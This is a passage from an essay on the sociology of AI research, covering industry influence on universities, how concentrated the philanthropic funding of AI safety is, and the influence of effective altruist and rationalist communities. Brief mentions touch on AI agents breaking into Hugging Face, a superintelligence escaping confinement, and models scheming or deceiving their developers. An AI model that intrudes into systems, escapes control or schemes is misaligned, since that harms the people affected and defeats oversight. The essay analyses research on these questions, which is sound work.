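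In *Academic Capitalism and the New Economy* (2004), Slaughter and Gary Rhoades stressed that administrators and professors helped commercialize universities by setting up offices to license inventions, courting companies and rewarding colleagues who did the same. This is their main departure from Bourdieu, who usually located the threat to a field's autonomy outside the field. He could reply that a dean who courts companies has institutional power rather than peer recognition, and has more to gain from outside allies than a good scientist does. This reply is weaker in AI, where some of the most respected scientists have founded companies.

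### Post-academic science

The physicist John Ziman told the Royal Society that a "postacademic" research culture was emerging, according to Times Higher Education's *Science 'losing its cutting edge'* (1995). He said this was partly because governments had decided that science was too large and expensive to set its own direction, and he warned that scientific objectivity might decline.

Ziman contrasted academic science with industrial science. P2P Foundation's *Post-Academic Science*, a wiki page based on an article by David Kellogg, lists the norms of each. The academic norms are Merton's four plus originality. Industrial science is proprietary (the employer may keep the results secret), local (it addresses the employer's particular problem), authoritarian (managers direct it), commissioned (someone orders it for a practical purpose) and expert (researchers are there to solve problems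 rather than to follow their own ideas). Post-academic science fits neither list. For example, a university group might publish everything it finds but study only what a sponsor has ordered.

Ziman (2000) held, in the chapter "New modes of knowledge production" of *Real Science*, that the social norms of science are inseparable from its standards of truth. The norm of communism, for instance, is tied to reliance on observations that others can repeat. Secrecy about an AI model therefore breaks both a social norm and a standard of evidence.

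Metapsychology's review of *Real Science* finds Ziman ambivalent about whether the change to post-academic science was for the worse. The change may also be reversible. Helga Nowotny wondered what Ziman would have made of the European Research Council, which funds research solely on scientific excellence. He might have seen it as a vindication of academic science or as a small niche for it.

### Mode 2, the triple helix and asymmetrical convergence

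*The New Production of Knowledge* (1994), which Michael Gibbons wrote with Nowotny and four others, calls traditional disciplinary science Mode 1. In Mode 2, people from universities, companies, government and elsewhere form temporary teams around a practical problem. Peers still judge the work, but the book adds other tests of quality, such as whether a solution is cost-effective, competitive in the market and acceptable to society.

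Gibbons and his colleagues disagree most sharply with Bourdieu about the market helping to decide which research is good. Bourdieu would call a field where this happens heteronomous and regard it as a loss. Gibbons and his colleagues saw a new and legitimate way of producing knowledge, which answers to more people than a closed circle of professors does.

The disagreement is partly about values, but it also depends on who the additional judges are. Suppose a hospital and a launch manager both rely on a researcher's test of a new AI model. Patients may be hurt if the test misses a dangerous fault, so the hospital has a strong reason to look for weaknesses in the test. The manager may prefer a test that misses the fault, at least until the launch is over. The case for Mode 2 is good when the users of research suffer from its errors rather than profit from them. AI companies do both at different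 times, since they also need to know whether their products work.

Henry Etzkowitz and Loet Leydesdorff proposed the triple helix model, in which universities, companies and the state remain distinct but depend on one another, negotiate, and take on some of one another's roles. For example, a university may found companies, and a company may train researchers. The model gives universities more weight than Mode 2 does, but this rests on the assumption that companies and the state still need them.

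Daniel Kleinman and Steven Vallas doubted that the exchange was equal. They used the term "asymmetrical convergence" for a process in which universities become more like businesses and companies adopt some academic customs, but business gains more. Yann LeCun defended such academic customs in May 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, one of the world's largest companies. In a tweet to Elon Musk, he took a position close to Merton's, saying that research must be published and reproducible to qualify as science.

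These theories lead to different expectations. If Mode 2 has replaced Mode 1 in AI, papers from universities and companies should look alike. If the triple helix model is right, universities and companies should collaborate often and adapt to each other. Under asymmetrical convergence, academics should do most of the adapting. If academic capitalism is widespread, outside money should also influence academics who have no company co-author. Bourdieu's theory is harder to test, since he expected some scientists to answer mainly to their peers and others to whoever pays them, but did not predict how many would do each.

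### Papers and code

Houssard's *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) compared about 9,250 AI papers that had published code. The papers covered computer vision, language processing, classifiers and expert systems. Academic teams, a category that included non-profits and government bodies, wrote about 79.5% of them. Mixed teams of academics and company researchers wrote 15.5%, and companies alone wrote 5.1%.

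Houssard measured the variety of topics by Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each topic. Entropy is higher when papers are spread evenly over many topics. He drew equal-sized samples and averaged the results so that the larger academic group wouldn't look more varied because of its size. Academics covered a wider range of topics in all four areas and combined them in less conventional ways. Mixed teams chose topics much as companies did.

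His other measures are less consistent. Academic teams went on to fully publish 23.2% of their preprints, mixed teams 14.3% and companies 4.7%. The mixed figure is almost exactly halfway between the other two, though Houssard takes it as a sign of heavy company influence. All three figures are so low that his data probably missed many conference papers. Python made up about 43% of the languages in academic code and 37% in both mixed and company code. But mixed teams resembled neither group in their use of CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, which had a share of about 5% in their code and only 3% in the code of academics and of companies.

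The finding that mixed teams lean towards industrial practice is therefore strongest for the choice of topic. Even there, the company may not have influenced the academics, since those who already preferred commercially useful topics would be more likely to find company partners. Comparing the same professor's papers with and without company co-authors would help separate the two explanations.

Mixed teams did best in both citations and GitHub stars, which programmers use to mark code projects they like. Purely academic papers got more citations than purely company ones, but fewer stars. Company money without academic partners therefore did not bring the most peer recognition, but an academic who gives a company some say over her topics may still be rewarded by her own peers, as asymmetrical convergence would suggest.

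Houssard concludes that purely academic teams remain distinct and that Mode 2 has not become a reality. He is right that AI has no single way of doing research. But convergence is a change over time, and he mainly compares groups with each other. Academic teams could have moved much closer to industrial practice and still differ from companies today.

### Papers that companies fund

Companies may also fund teams that have no company author. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences for funders. The industry-funded share rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures understate the role of companies because company researchers often have no grant to acknowledge.

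From 2018 to 2022, the median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers without declared funding. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of industry-funded papers had high impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other groups. These percentages are misleading because each is a group's h5-index divided by its number of papers, so the citation threshold for high impact differs between groups. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers had at least 570 citations each, but the publicly funded group had an index of 893, so its papers needed at least 893 citations to be counted as high impact.

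The medians show a real difference in attention, but not its cause. Companies may choose to fund promising researchers, or their money may pay for better experiments. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. But the share of variation is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

The study provides better evidence that industry-funded papers attract attention than for its claim that industry-funded research is more insular. Industry-funded papers cite other industry-funded papers 2 percentage points more than average, but publicly funded papers and unfunded papers each have an even stronger bias towards their own group. The bias towards recent work is also small. The average cited paper was 4.8 years old for industry-funded research and about 5 years old for the rest.

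### How often academics and companies collaborate

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, studied about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025. Their collaboration index is the share of papers with both academic and company authors, divided by the share expected if authors teamed up at random. If a proportion a of authors are academics and the rest work for companies, a random team of k people is mixed with probability 1 − aᵏ − (1 − a)ᵏ. With three academics for every company researcher, about 76% of random five-person teams would be mixed. If only 19% actually were, the index would be 0.19/0.76, or 0.25.

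The index mostly lay between 0.23 and 0.37, and between 0.33 and 0.47 after Maganur and Kejriwal estimated the affiliations they had been unable to identify. It never came close to 1, the value expected under random mixing. But people usually write papers with colleagues at their own institution, so researchers from any two universities would probably score far below 1 too. A comparison with biology or chemistry would show whether AI is unusual.

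By this index, universities and companies were neither merging nor drifting apart, although Maganur and Kejriwal write of a deepening divide. The index was fairly stable, with no clear trend in machine learning or language research and a modest rise in human-computer interaction.

In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that about 70% of people with new AI doctorates went into industry. They also found that company researchers helped write 38% of papers at leading conferences in 2020, up from 22% in 2000. In Maganur and Kejriwal's adjusted counts, 36% of preprints had a company author in both 2021 and 2025. Companies' share of published work may therefore have stopped growing, although conference papers and preprints are not directly comparable. Their share of all research may still have grown, since they keep some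 of it secret.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compared large technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. Gnewuch and Ruas cite its finding that 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in top journals had an author with financial ties to these companies. Their own figure of 9% for 2022 does not mean that such ties have become rare, because an author may have received company money for other work even if the company did not pay for the paper.

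### How university researchers handle industry

Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) asked academics about industry's influence in *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, which draws on 90 interviews from May 2022 to March 2023. Much of the pressure to work with companies came from universities and national research funders, which wanted research with "impact" and took this to mean applied work with outside partners. Promotion could depend on arranging such partnerships. Many participants also had insecure jobs and expected to move between universities and companies, which gave them another reason to stay on good terms with industry.

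This supports Slaughter and Rhoades's claim that academics and their institutions help to create commercial pressure. One humanities scholar said that a more traditional career would have suited their interests better, but that it made sense to "shape a research agenda that could get funded". Several participants worried less about industry's influence than about industry losing interest in them. Such attitudes are probably less common than the sample suggests, because Berman and colleagues recruited from research networks with "AI" in their names, which mostly existed to connect universities with companies and government.

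Some participants resisted by describing their existing research in terms that would appeal to industry. Researchers who repeat their funders' vocabulary may therefore still be choosing their own questions, and an observer would have to compare their grant applications with what they then studied to find out. Other participants had changed their research to suit industry. Berman and colleagues also noticed that participants, like technology companies, valued "scale", meaning wide use of their algorithms and data in many settings. They may have borrowed this value from industry, though scientists wanted general results long before technology companies existed.

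### What remains open about AI safety

For AI in general, the evidence fits asymmetrical convergence and academic capitalism better than a complete change to Mode 2. Academics who work with companies tend to choose the same kinds of topics as companies, and universities encourage such partnerships, but much academic work remains distinct.

None of these studies examined safety research separately. Safety researchers may depend more on companies than other AI researchers do, because many of their questions concern the newest models. But a professor who tests a chatbot for deception may find something its maker wants hidden, so she is a less attractive partner than one who makes the chatbot faster. Companies may therefore influence safety research partly by declining to collaborate, which would not show up in counts of joint papers.

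The data sources also limit both studies. Houssard needed published code, but a company that tests an unreleased model may release neither the model nor the code. Gnewuch and Ruas studied conference papers, so their data leave out the reports that companies put on their own websites.

The categories fit AI safety even less well. Houssard counted non-profits as academic, while Maganur and Kejriwal treated many ".org" addresses as ambiguous, so an evaluator such as METR could be classed as either academic or unknown. Gnewuch and Ruas grouped non-profit and state funders together, so a grant from Coefficient Giving would probably count the same as one from a national science agency. A safety group that replaced a company's money with a donor's would look more independent in their data, regardless of what the donor expected in return.

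## Dependence on a few philanthropic donors

A donor may expect nothing in return for a grant and still influence what researchers do. Suppose the researcher resigns from the frontier lab over her unpublished paper and wants to continue the work at a non-profit. If twenty donors might pay for it, she can describe the project as she sees it and look for one who agrees. If one donor provides most of the money, she will study its past grants, ask recipients what its staff like, and probably change her proposal without being asked.

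### Influence without orders

A large donor's programme officers investigate proposals and recommend grants, so they in effect referee research before it is done. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the officer who investigated it. The funder approved $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after first talking to its founder, the Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman.

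Fast decisions help researchers who would otherwise wait months, and the grant officers may know the subject well. But the officers don't compete with the applicants, so they lack a competitor's motive to search for faults, which Bourdieu's argument relies on. Their mistakes are also harder to correct than a journal's. An author can send a rejected paper to another journal, but a rejected applicant may find no other donor of similar size and never do the experiment.

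Other people may also treat a grant as a sign of quality. Manifund, a platform where selected experts give away donors' money, cites a $143,000 grant that four people made in August 2023 to start the research group Timaeus. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new organisation for which Coefficient approved $160 million, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has made so far. The early money may have paid for good research, or it may have reassured later funders that sensible people trusted the group. Manifund picked this example because it turned out well, so the example can't show which effect mattered more.

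A dominant donor affects which organisations exist and how large they become. Coefficient encourages the groups it likes to propose bigger budgets. Its officers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. They also look for people to found organisations they think the field lacks.

Losing a donor can harm an organisation as much as the donor's preferences can. The FTX Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, made named grants worth $18.7 million between February and August 2022, and perhaps $32 million in all, according to a 2026 dataset of AI safety grants. FTX collapsed that November, and some recipients had to return their grants. Redwood had received $6.6 million from FTX that year and $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient). In 2023 it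 received $5.3 million from Open Philanthropy and nothing from FTX. Redwood survived, but an organisation funded only by FTX might have closed.

### What the 2026 dataset contains

The dataset, published without peer review, records 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as the founding of an organisation, a publication or a grant. Each entry has a primary source, such as a funder's announcement, a tax filing or a government page. The 79 itemised grants total about $764 million. The dataset lists venture capital separately because investors expect a return, and the grant total excludes donors' yearly figures to avoid counting the same money twice.

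Open Philanthropy was the largest private donor. It mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its yearly funding for technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, mostly because of one $30 million grant to OpenAI. It peaked at $81.7 million in 2021, then fell to about $46 million in 2023 and $28 million in 2024.

From 2023, governments announced larger sums, including about $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute and its programmes. Government money appears to have overtaken philanthropy around that time.

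That conclusion depends heavily on which grants the author found. The author searched recent years several times, so some of the apparent growth reflects the extra searching. Seventy-nine grants is also a very small number, since Coefficient alone made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, according to an informal tally of funders. Some of the government entries are budgets that ministers promised over four or five years, not money already spent.

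### How concentrated the funding is

A common measure of concentration is the sum of squared shares, Σ s², where s is each funder's share of the total. It equals 1 if a single funder provides everything and 1/n if n funders provide equal amounts, so two equal funders would produce a value of 0.5.

The dataset contains about $128 million in grants from 2014 to 2019. Three Open Philanthropy grants make up $90.6 million of this: $55 million to found a policy centre at Georgetown University, the $30 million for OpenAI, and $5.6 million for the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Open Philanthropy therefore gave at least 71% of the total, and the sum of the donors' squared shares was at least 0.50 (0.71²), regardless of who gave the rest.

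The same method gives rough values for two later periods. The table omits 2020 and 2021, when the total was below $60 million.

| Period | Total | Largest funder's share | Sum of squared shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | $128 million | Open Philanthropy, at least 71% | at least 0.50 |
| 2022–2023 | $242 million | UK AI Security Institute, about 52% | about 0.35 |
| 2024–mid-2026 | $335 million | ARIA (a British research agency), about 22% | 0.11–0.14 |
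| 2024–mid-2026, using Coefficient's own totals for 2024 and 2025 | $790–850 million | Coefficient, 61–66% | 0.39–0.45 |

The third row probably understates AI safety's dependence on one donor. It shows funding about as spread out as it would be among seven to nine equal funders, but at most $63 million of the money in that row can have come from Coefficient. Coefficient reports committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which includes training newcomers. Its definition is broader than the dataset's, which explains part of the difference. With Coefficient's totals, funding is about as concentrated as it would be with two or three equal funders. The second row probably understates concentration among private donors too, since it includes only $16 million from Open Philanthropy for two years.

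The result also depends on whether we count ARIA and the AI Security Institute as one funder, since both spend the British state's money. Together they provided about 32% of the total in the third row.

The number of donors can differ from the number of independent judges deciding which research gets funded. When Open Philanthropy changed its name in November 2025, it reorganised its work into 13 funds that other donors can join. If one team of programme officers chooses a fund's grants, applicants still face a single set of judges even if the fund has fifty donors. Manifund, by contrast, lets several experts each spend part of the same donor's money, so an applicant turned down by one can try another.

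The new funds have probably done little so far to diversify AI safety money. The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free* reported at the time of the change that outside donors had given more than $300 million on Coefficient's advice, mostly for global health. Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

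Other donors are also growing. By the informal tally, Coefficient's share of private AI safety grants will fall from over 70% in 2025 to about 56% in 2026, partly because the OpenAI Foundation, which made no such grants in 2025, may give about $250 million in 2026. The foundation's wealth is a large stake in OpenAI, so donor concentration, measured by the sum of squared shares, can fall while researchers become more dependent on the fortunes of AI companies.

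### Money from AI company shares

Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In November the company listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts the founders' pledge at $112 billion at that price. Much of it will go to causes such as global health, but 1% would exceed what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year. Anthropic's 5,300 employees may also give a great deal, and the company matches their gifts of stock with its own shares, but many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring.

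Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, Musk outline duelling approaches to AI-era philanthropy* estimated the shares' value at $75 billion to $100 billion before the listing. The fund will be a limited liability company rather than a foundation. Steven Dean, a law professor, told Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that the fund would not have to give anything away and that Anthropic could take the money back. Researchers who rely on the fund would therefore depend on Anthropic.

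The founders' and employees' own gifts are harder to classify. Legally the money belongs to individuals, who may be generous and may disagree with their employer. But its value depends on the company's share price. Suppose a foundation holds half its assets in one AI company's shares, and one of its grantees publishes a finding that halves the price. The foundation loses a quarter of its assets and has to make fewer grants, so it may not renew the grantee's. The grantee can foresee this and may feel pressure not to publish, even if nobody threatens it.

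Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their valuations. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Non-profits that hire in expectation of this money may be in trouble if share prices fall, even if no donor interferes with their work.

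Donors who still work at an AI company may also help decide what research the company publishes and then pay outsiders to check it. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes how Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, led the February 2026 revision of the company's policy on managing risks. The policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. A non-profit that owns no Anthropic shares might still rely on donations from people who do.

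Recipients have different rules about accepting money from AI companies and their staff. METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI had no published policy on gifts from the companies' employees. An employee can also easily bypass a rule about direct gifts without meaning to, by giving to a fund whose managers choose the recipients.

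Coefficient's main donors have a similar conflict of interest. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the couple moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel any perception of a conflict, and that the stake was worth an estimated $500 million that November. They own no part of OpenAI. Forbes later estimated the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth up to $12 billion at the listing price.

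In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that this stake compromised METR's evaluations of Anthropic, because the couple's foundations support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the allegation without checking it. Moskovitz replied that the shares bring him "no personal benefit", and Berger said the shares had not gone to Coefficient itself. Moskovitz's reply addresses the suspicion of personal greed, but a foundation may also want its shares to rise so that it can do more good. Still, the ownership link is not evidence that METR softened a report. Bass would need to find a result that METR withheld or weakened, or show that it treats Anthropic more leniently than other companies whose models perform similarly.

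### A single point of control or the only willing donors

Critics think that a few like-minded donors have too much control over which ideas get attention. According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the popularity of mechanistic interpretability partly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers." Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient may instead have thought the campaigns ineffective, but outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing its reasons.

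The dataset provides some evidence against Hendrycks's explanation. It includes only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, yet the number of interpretability papers in it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Governance had more money than its number of papers would predict. If researchers simply followed grants, these patterns would be surprising. But AI companies pay many interpretability researchers directly, and donors' general support for an organisation can also fund this work. Hendrycks also blamed Anthropic's leaders, whose influence would not show up in grant data.

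The donors' defenders can point out that hardly anyone else was willing to fund safety research. Moskovitz and Tuna gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute a decade ago to reduce risks from AI. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". American federal agencies still have little interest in funding it. Without these donors, there might be fewer independent safety researchers, and more safety researchers would work for AI companies.

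Defenders add that donors who fear a catastrophe want true answers, since false reassurance could be fatal. This is a good reason to expect them to tolerate bad news about AI, but less reason to expect them to welcome good news or research that questions the basis for their fears, especially if donors and researchers share the same beliefs.

In October 2025 Coefficient acknowledged part of the problem when it said it held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which has published much of the criticism. That is to its credit, although tolerating critical journalists is not the same as funding researchers who reject its priorities.

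To make their case, critics would need to show that applicants lose grants because of their likely conclusions rather than the quality of their proposals. Experts with no ties to the donor could rate a sample of accepted and rejected proposals without knowing which was which. If the rejected proposals were just as good but more often challenged the donor's beliefs or investments, that would be strong evidence of heteronomy. It would also help to know whether researchers changed topics before or after the donor changed its priorities, since the donor may be following the researchers.

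The early grants show that the donors had foresight, but their defenders need evidence about how the donors use their power now. They could check whether donors renewed the grants of researchers who published sound results that contradicted the donor's views or hurt its investments. Redwood's part in investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face is a rather easy test, because Coefficient's main donors own no OpenAI shares and have a stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's largest rival. An equally damaging investigation of Anthropic would be a harder test, particularly if the investigators needed a new grant the following year.

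## The influence of the effective altruist and rationalist communities

Many donors and researchers in AI safety came to the subject through effective altruism or the rationalist community. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources, and many of its donors rank AI risk among the top causes. Some effective altruists are longtermists, who give great weight to people who may live in the distant future. The rationalist community formed around the forum LessWrong, where much early writing on AI alignment appeared. Its best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago.

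A researcher gains little independence by changing donors if the new donor and most of her colleagues share the old donor's beliefs.

### The charge

Critics of these communities argue roughly as follows:

1. The community's moral and empirical beliefs select the problems, for example deceptive models rather than biased hiring software.
2. Membership makes it easier to enter AI safety.
3. Researchers gain most of their standing from other members.
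4. Therefore an outside creed governs the research.

In *AI going rogue*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) review the tacit assumptions behind existential risk from AI and argue that attention should shift from the worst possible outcome to how people build AI into society. David Krueger gives an example of such an assumption in *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*. He says people on LessWrong have traditionally supposed that a superintelligence might be arbitrarily smart, and so could work out how to escape even if it answered only one yes-or-no question a day. He notes that many people dispute this.

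However, the conclusion does not follow from the first three steps. Oncologists agree that cancer is bad, enter the profession through other oncologists' laboratories and want their respect, but no creed governs oncology. The argument requires a further premise, that community members give or withhold standing based on a researcher's beliefs.

### The rival reading

The same facts could describe a young field that has won its autonomy. The early alignment researchers took up a question that hardly any university, company or ministry thought worth asking. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics viewed them with suspicion, as if they were recruiting for a religion. If the researchers had let those academics choose their problems, they would have submitted to outside judges, and AI safety research might not exist today. Instead they set their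 own requirements for entry, trained newcomers and criticised one another's work in public.

Bourdieu thought every field needs its members to share a conviction that its game is worth playing, which he called *illusio*. Mathematicians, for example, write for each other about problems that most people find pointless. On this reading, a newcomer to AI safety who has to take AI risk seriously before anyone listens is showing the ordinary commitment that any field requires.

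### What would separate the two readings

Both readings predict that members share beliefs, have close ties and judge one another's work. They differ on what happens to a member who refutes a central belief. Suppose the researcher from the frontier lab, now at a non-profit, shows in careful experiments that models deceive people only when a prompt pushes them to, and that larger models are no more prone to it. In an autonomous field, her rivals would try to disprove the result and respect her more if they failed. In a field governed by a creed, they would call the result irrelevant or dangerous, and she would find it harder to get her next job.

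The test of autonomy is whether members gain as much standing from refuting a central belief as from equally good work that supports it. Disagreement alone is not enough evidence, since theologians also argue fiercely within a creed. Outside experts could rate the studies' methods with the results removed, and the researchers' careers could then be followed. It would also help to separate members who think the danger is smaller than their colleagues believe from those who think it is greater, because the second group questions much less.

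The test works only for empirical beliefs, because no experiment can refute a moral belief such as the view that preventing extinction matters more than reducing bias. For moral beliefs, one can instead ask whether people who reject them still gain recognition for their technical work.

Nobody seems to have carried out this comparison, but two funders have offered to pay for dissent. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022), Beckstead promised between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed the FTX Future Fund's fundamental assumptions about AI. The fund collapsed with FTX before it could award the prizes. Open Philanthropy held a similar contest in 2023, and one winning essay argued that the chance of a model deceiving its trainers by default was below 1%. This counts against the charge, although a prize from a donor does not show that the essayist's peers valued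 the work.

### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton began studying AI safety in spring 2022. In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture*, Ahmed (2023) explains that they read the founding texts on existential risk, identified the research, fellowships and community-building that funders supported, and described what this money produced.

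*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) argues that overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. It describes four kinds of activity that sustain this community: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. Some of these competitions offered up to $1 million in total, and a growing number took place at academic computer science conferences.

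The study supports the first two steps of the charge better than the third. Ahmed reports that a growing number of newcomers have no affiliation with effective altruism or longtermism but still have to pass through institutions shaped by those ideas, which gives members an advantage. But researchers who start from what these funders pay for will mostly find the funders' own institutions. Ahmed and colleagues also did not compare the careers of members who accepted the central beliefs with those of members who rejected them. Ahmed asks whether the ideas could become an "epistemic monoculture" that crowds out other views, but a study of this design can't answer that question.

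She also describes the official concern with existential risk as a concern about what might happen hundreds of years from now. That was already wrong about many safety researchers in 2023, who feared a catastrophe within decades or sooner. The difference matters because forecasts about the next few years can be checked much sooner than beliefs about the distant future.

The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a complaint in the issue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists constrain what computer scientists can publish. The editors therefore had a position of their own. That makes a friendly reception there weak evidence for the study, but it is no reason to reject it.

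One reader of Ahmed's blog post predicted that newcomers would soon outnumber established members and change the community's character. Applications to MATS have since risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Any change in character depends on whom the programme accepts, and its scoring of applicants' views on AI risk may favour people who already share the community's views.

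### Social ties

Transformer, whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving, describes how work and private life overlap in AI safety. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and it has also hired people from Coefficient and from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation close to effective altruism. Paul Christiano, who joined the US government's AI safety institute in 2024, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Almost every safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners at a frontier lab or in their own office.

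Most people Transformer interviewed thought researchers handled these ties in good faith. Academics often marry each other too, and a small community that worked almost alone for a decade was bound to become close. Transformer did not compare AI safety with another field of similar size, so its interviews can't show that the ties are unusual.

Friendship, unlike professional rivalry, could discourage researchers from testing each other's claims. A researcher may enjoy refuting a competitor's central claim, but if he is also her housemate and his partner assesses her grant applications, she may decide to study something else.

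### How the forums give recognition

Readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a more selective site that the LessWrong team runs, give recognition through votes. A post's score, or karma, is the total weight of its upvotes minus the total weight of its downvotes. The EA Forum, the main forum for effective altruists, uses a similar system. There, one ordinary upvote, three strong upvotes worth two points each and one downvote give a post 6 points. Readers' votes gain weight as their own karma rises. If the three strong upvotes were worth six points each, the same five readers would give the post 18 points.

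Earlier readers' opinions help decide whose votes count for more later. This may improve the ranking if those readers rewarded good judgment, but if they rewarded agreement, dissenters' votes will count for less and the bias will sustain itself. Academic editors do something similar when they choose referees who have already published.

The Alignment Forum adds a second barrier. In 2021 the forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* put its membership at 50 to 100. Members could post without review and promote other people's work from LessWrong to the forum. To join, a candidate usually needed several members to be excited about their writing, and even excellent professional work on alignment was not enough. Non-members could submit posts and wait a few days for a decision, or write on LessWrong and hope a member would notice.

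The Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ* says the forum keeps its own karma score, separate from LessWrong's. Members' votes add to this score, according to *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum?* The moderator who answered that question planned to read a candidate's comments and consider whether he would reliably promote similar content, but he found it hard to say what made a comment helpful.

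Both readings can explain such vagueness. An expert moderator may be using trained judgment of the kind Polanyi described, but vague criteria also gave Bourdieu's Parisian patrons power over candidates. To judge which reading fits better, an outsider would need to know which posts members had declined to promote, and why.

LessWrong's voting data may provide better evidence. Since 2022, readers have been able to vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it. If well-argued comments against the community's central beliefs regularly get high karma and low agreement, readers are rewarding competence in people they think are wrong. Someone could count such comments and check whether the people who wrote them later became members of the Alignment Forum.

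### Why some researchers avoid academic venues

In *Publish or perish* (2023), a LessWrong post, David Krueger describes urging safety researchers outside universities and companies to publish in machine learning venues. They first replied that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. When pressed, they said they didn't know how to write such papers, and finally that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. Transformer presents these as the reasons such researchers tend to give. But Krueger called his account a stylised version of a few conversations, so it can't show how common these reasons are.

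Krueger also offered a cynical explanation, which was that researchers who don't publish properly protect themselves from competition. Newcomers have to come to them, and more skilled rivals never arrive to show that the work is wrong. He stressed that he was describing an incentive, not accusing anyone of deliberately acting on it. Readers objected that anyone can follow a link to a forum post, and that people who write only for the forum risk losing credit for their ideas. They thought researchers might just be exaggerating how much effort a boring task takes.

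The forum's defenders can reasonably point out that posts appear immediately and that critics argue with the author in public, whereas academic referees usually write in private. The Alignment Forum described its votes as a kind of peer review. One commenter, who had worked full-time on alignment for two years, thought that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have known them if he had spent the same time on journal articles. Speed also matters if AI changes so quickly that a correct result is out of date by the time a journal publishes it.

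Open discussion exposes mistakes and repeated research only if people who can recognise them take part. Another commenter showed forum articles to people in machine learning, who could not tell what some of the articles meant. A third thought that academic reviewers would quickly reject some of this work because it repeats research its authors have never heard of.

The rival reading most needs qualifying here. In Bourdieu's account, autonomous scientists answer to all their competent competitors, whereas Krueger's acquaintances had chosen which competitors to answer. Yet Krueger made his criticism on the community's forum, where a later reviewer called it important and reported significant movement towards academic publishing over the following two years. Members can evidently get a hearing by criticising the community's habits, at least if they share its fear of AI, as Krueger does.

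### Scheming models and talking apes

Research on scheming is closer to a central belief of these communities. An AI system schemes if it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a review from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares studies of scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. It includes no new experiments.

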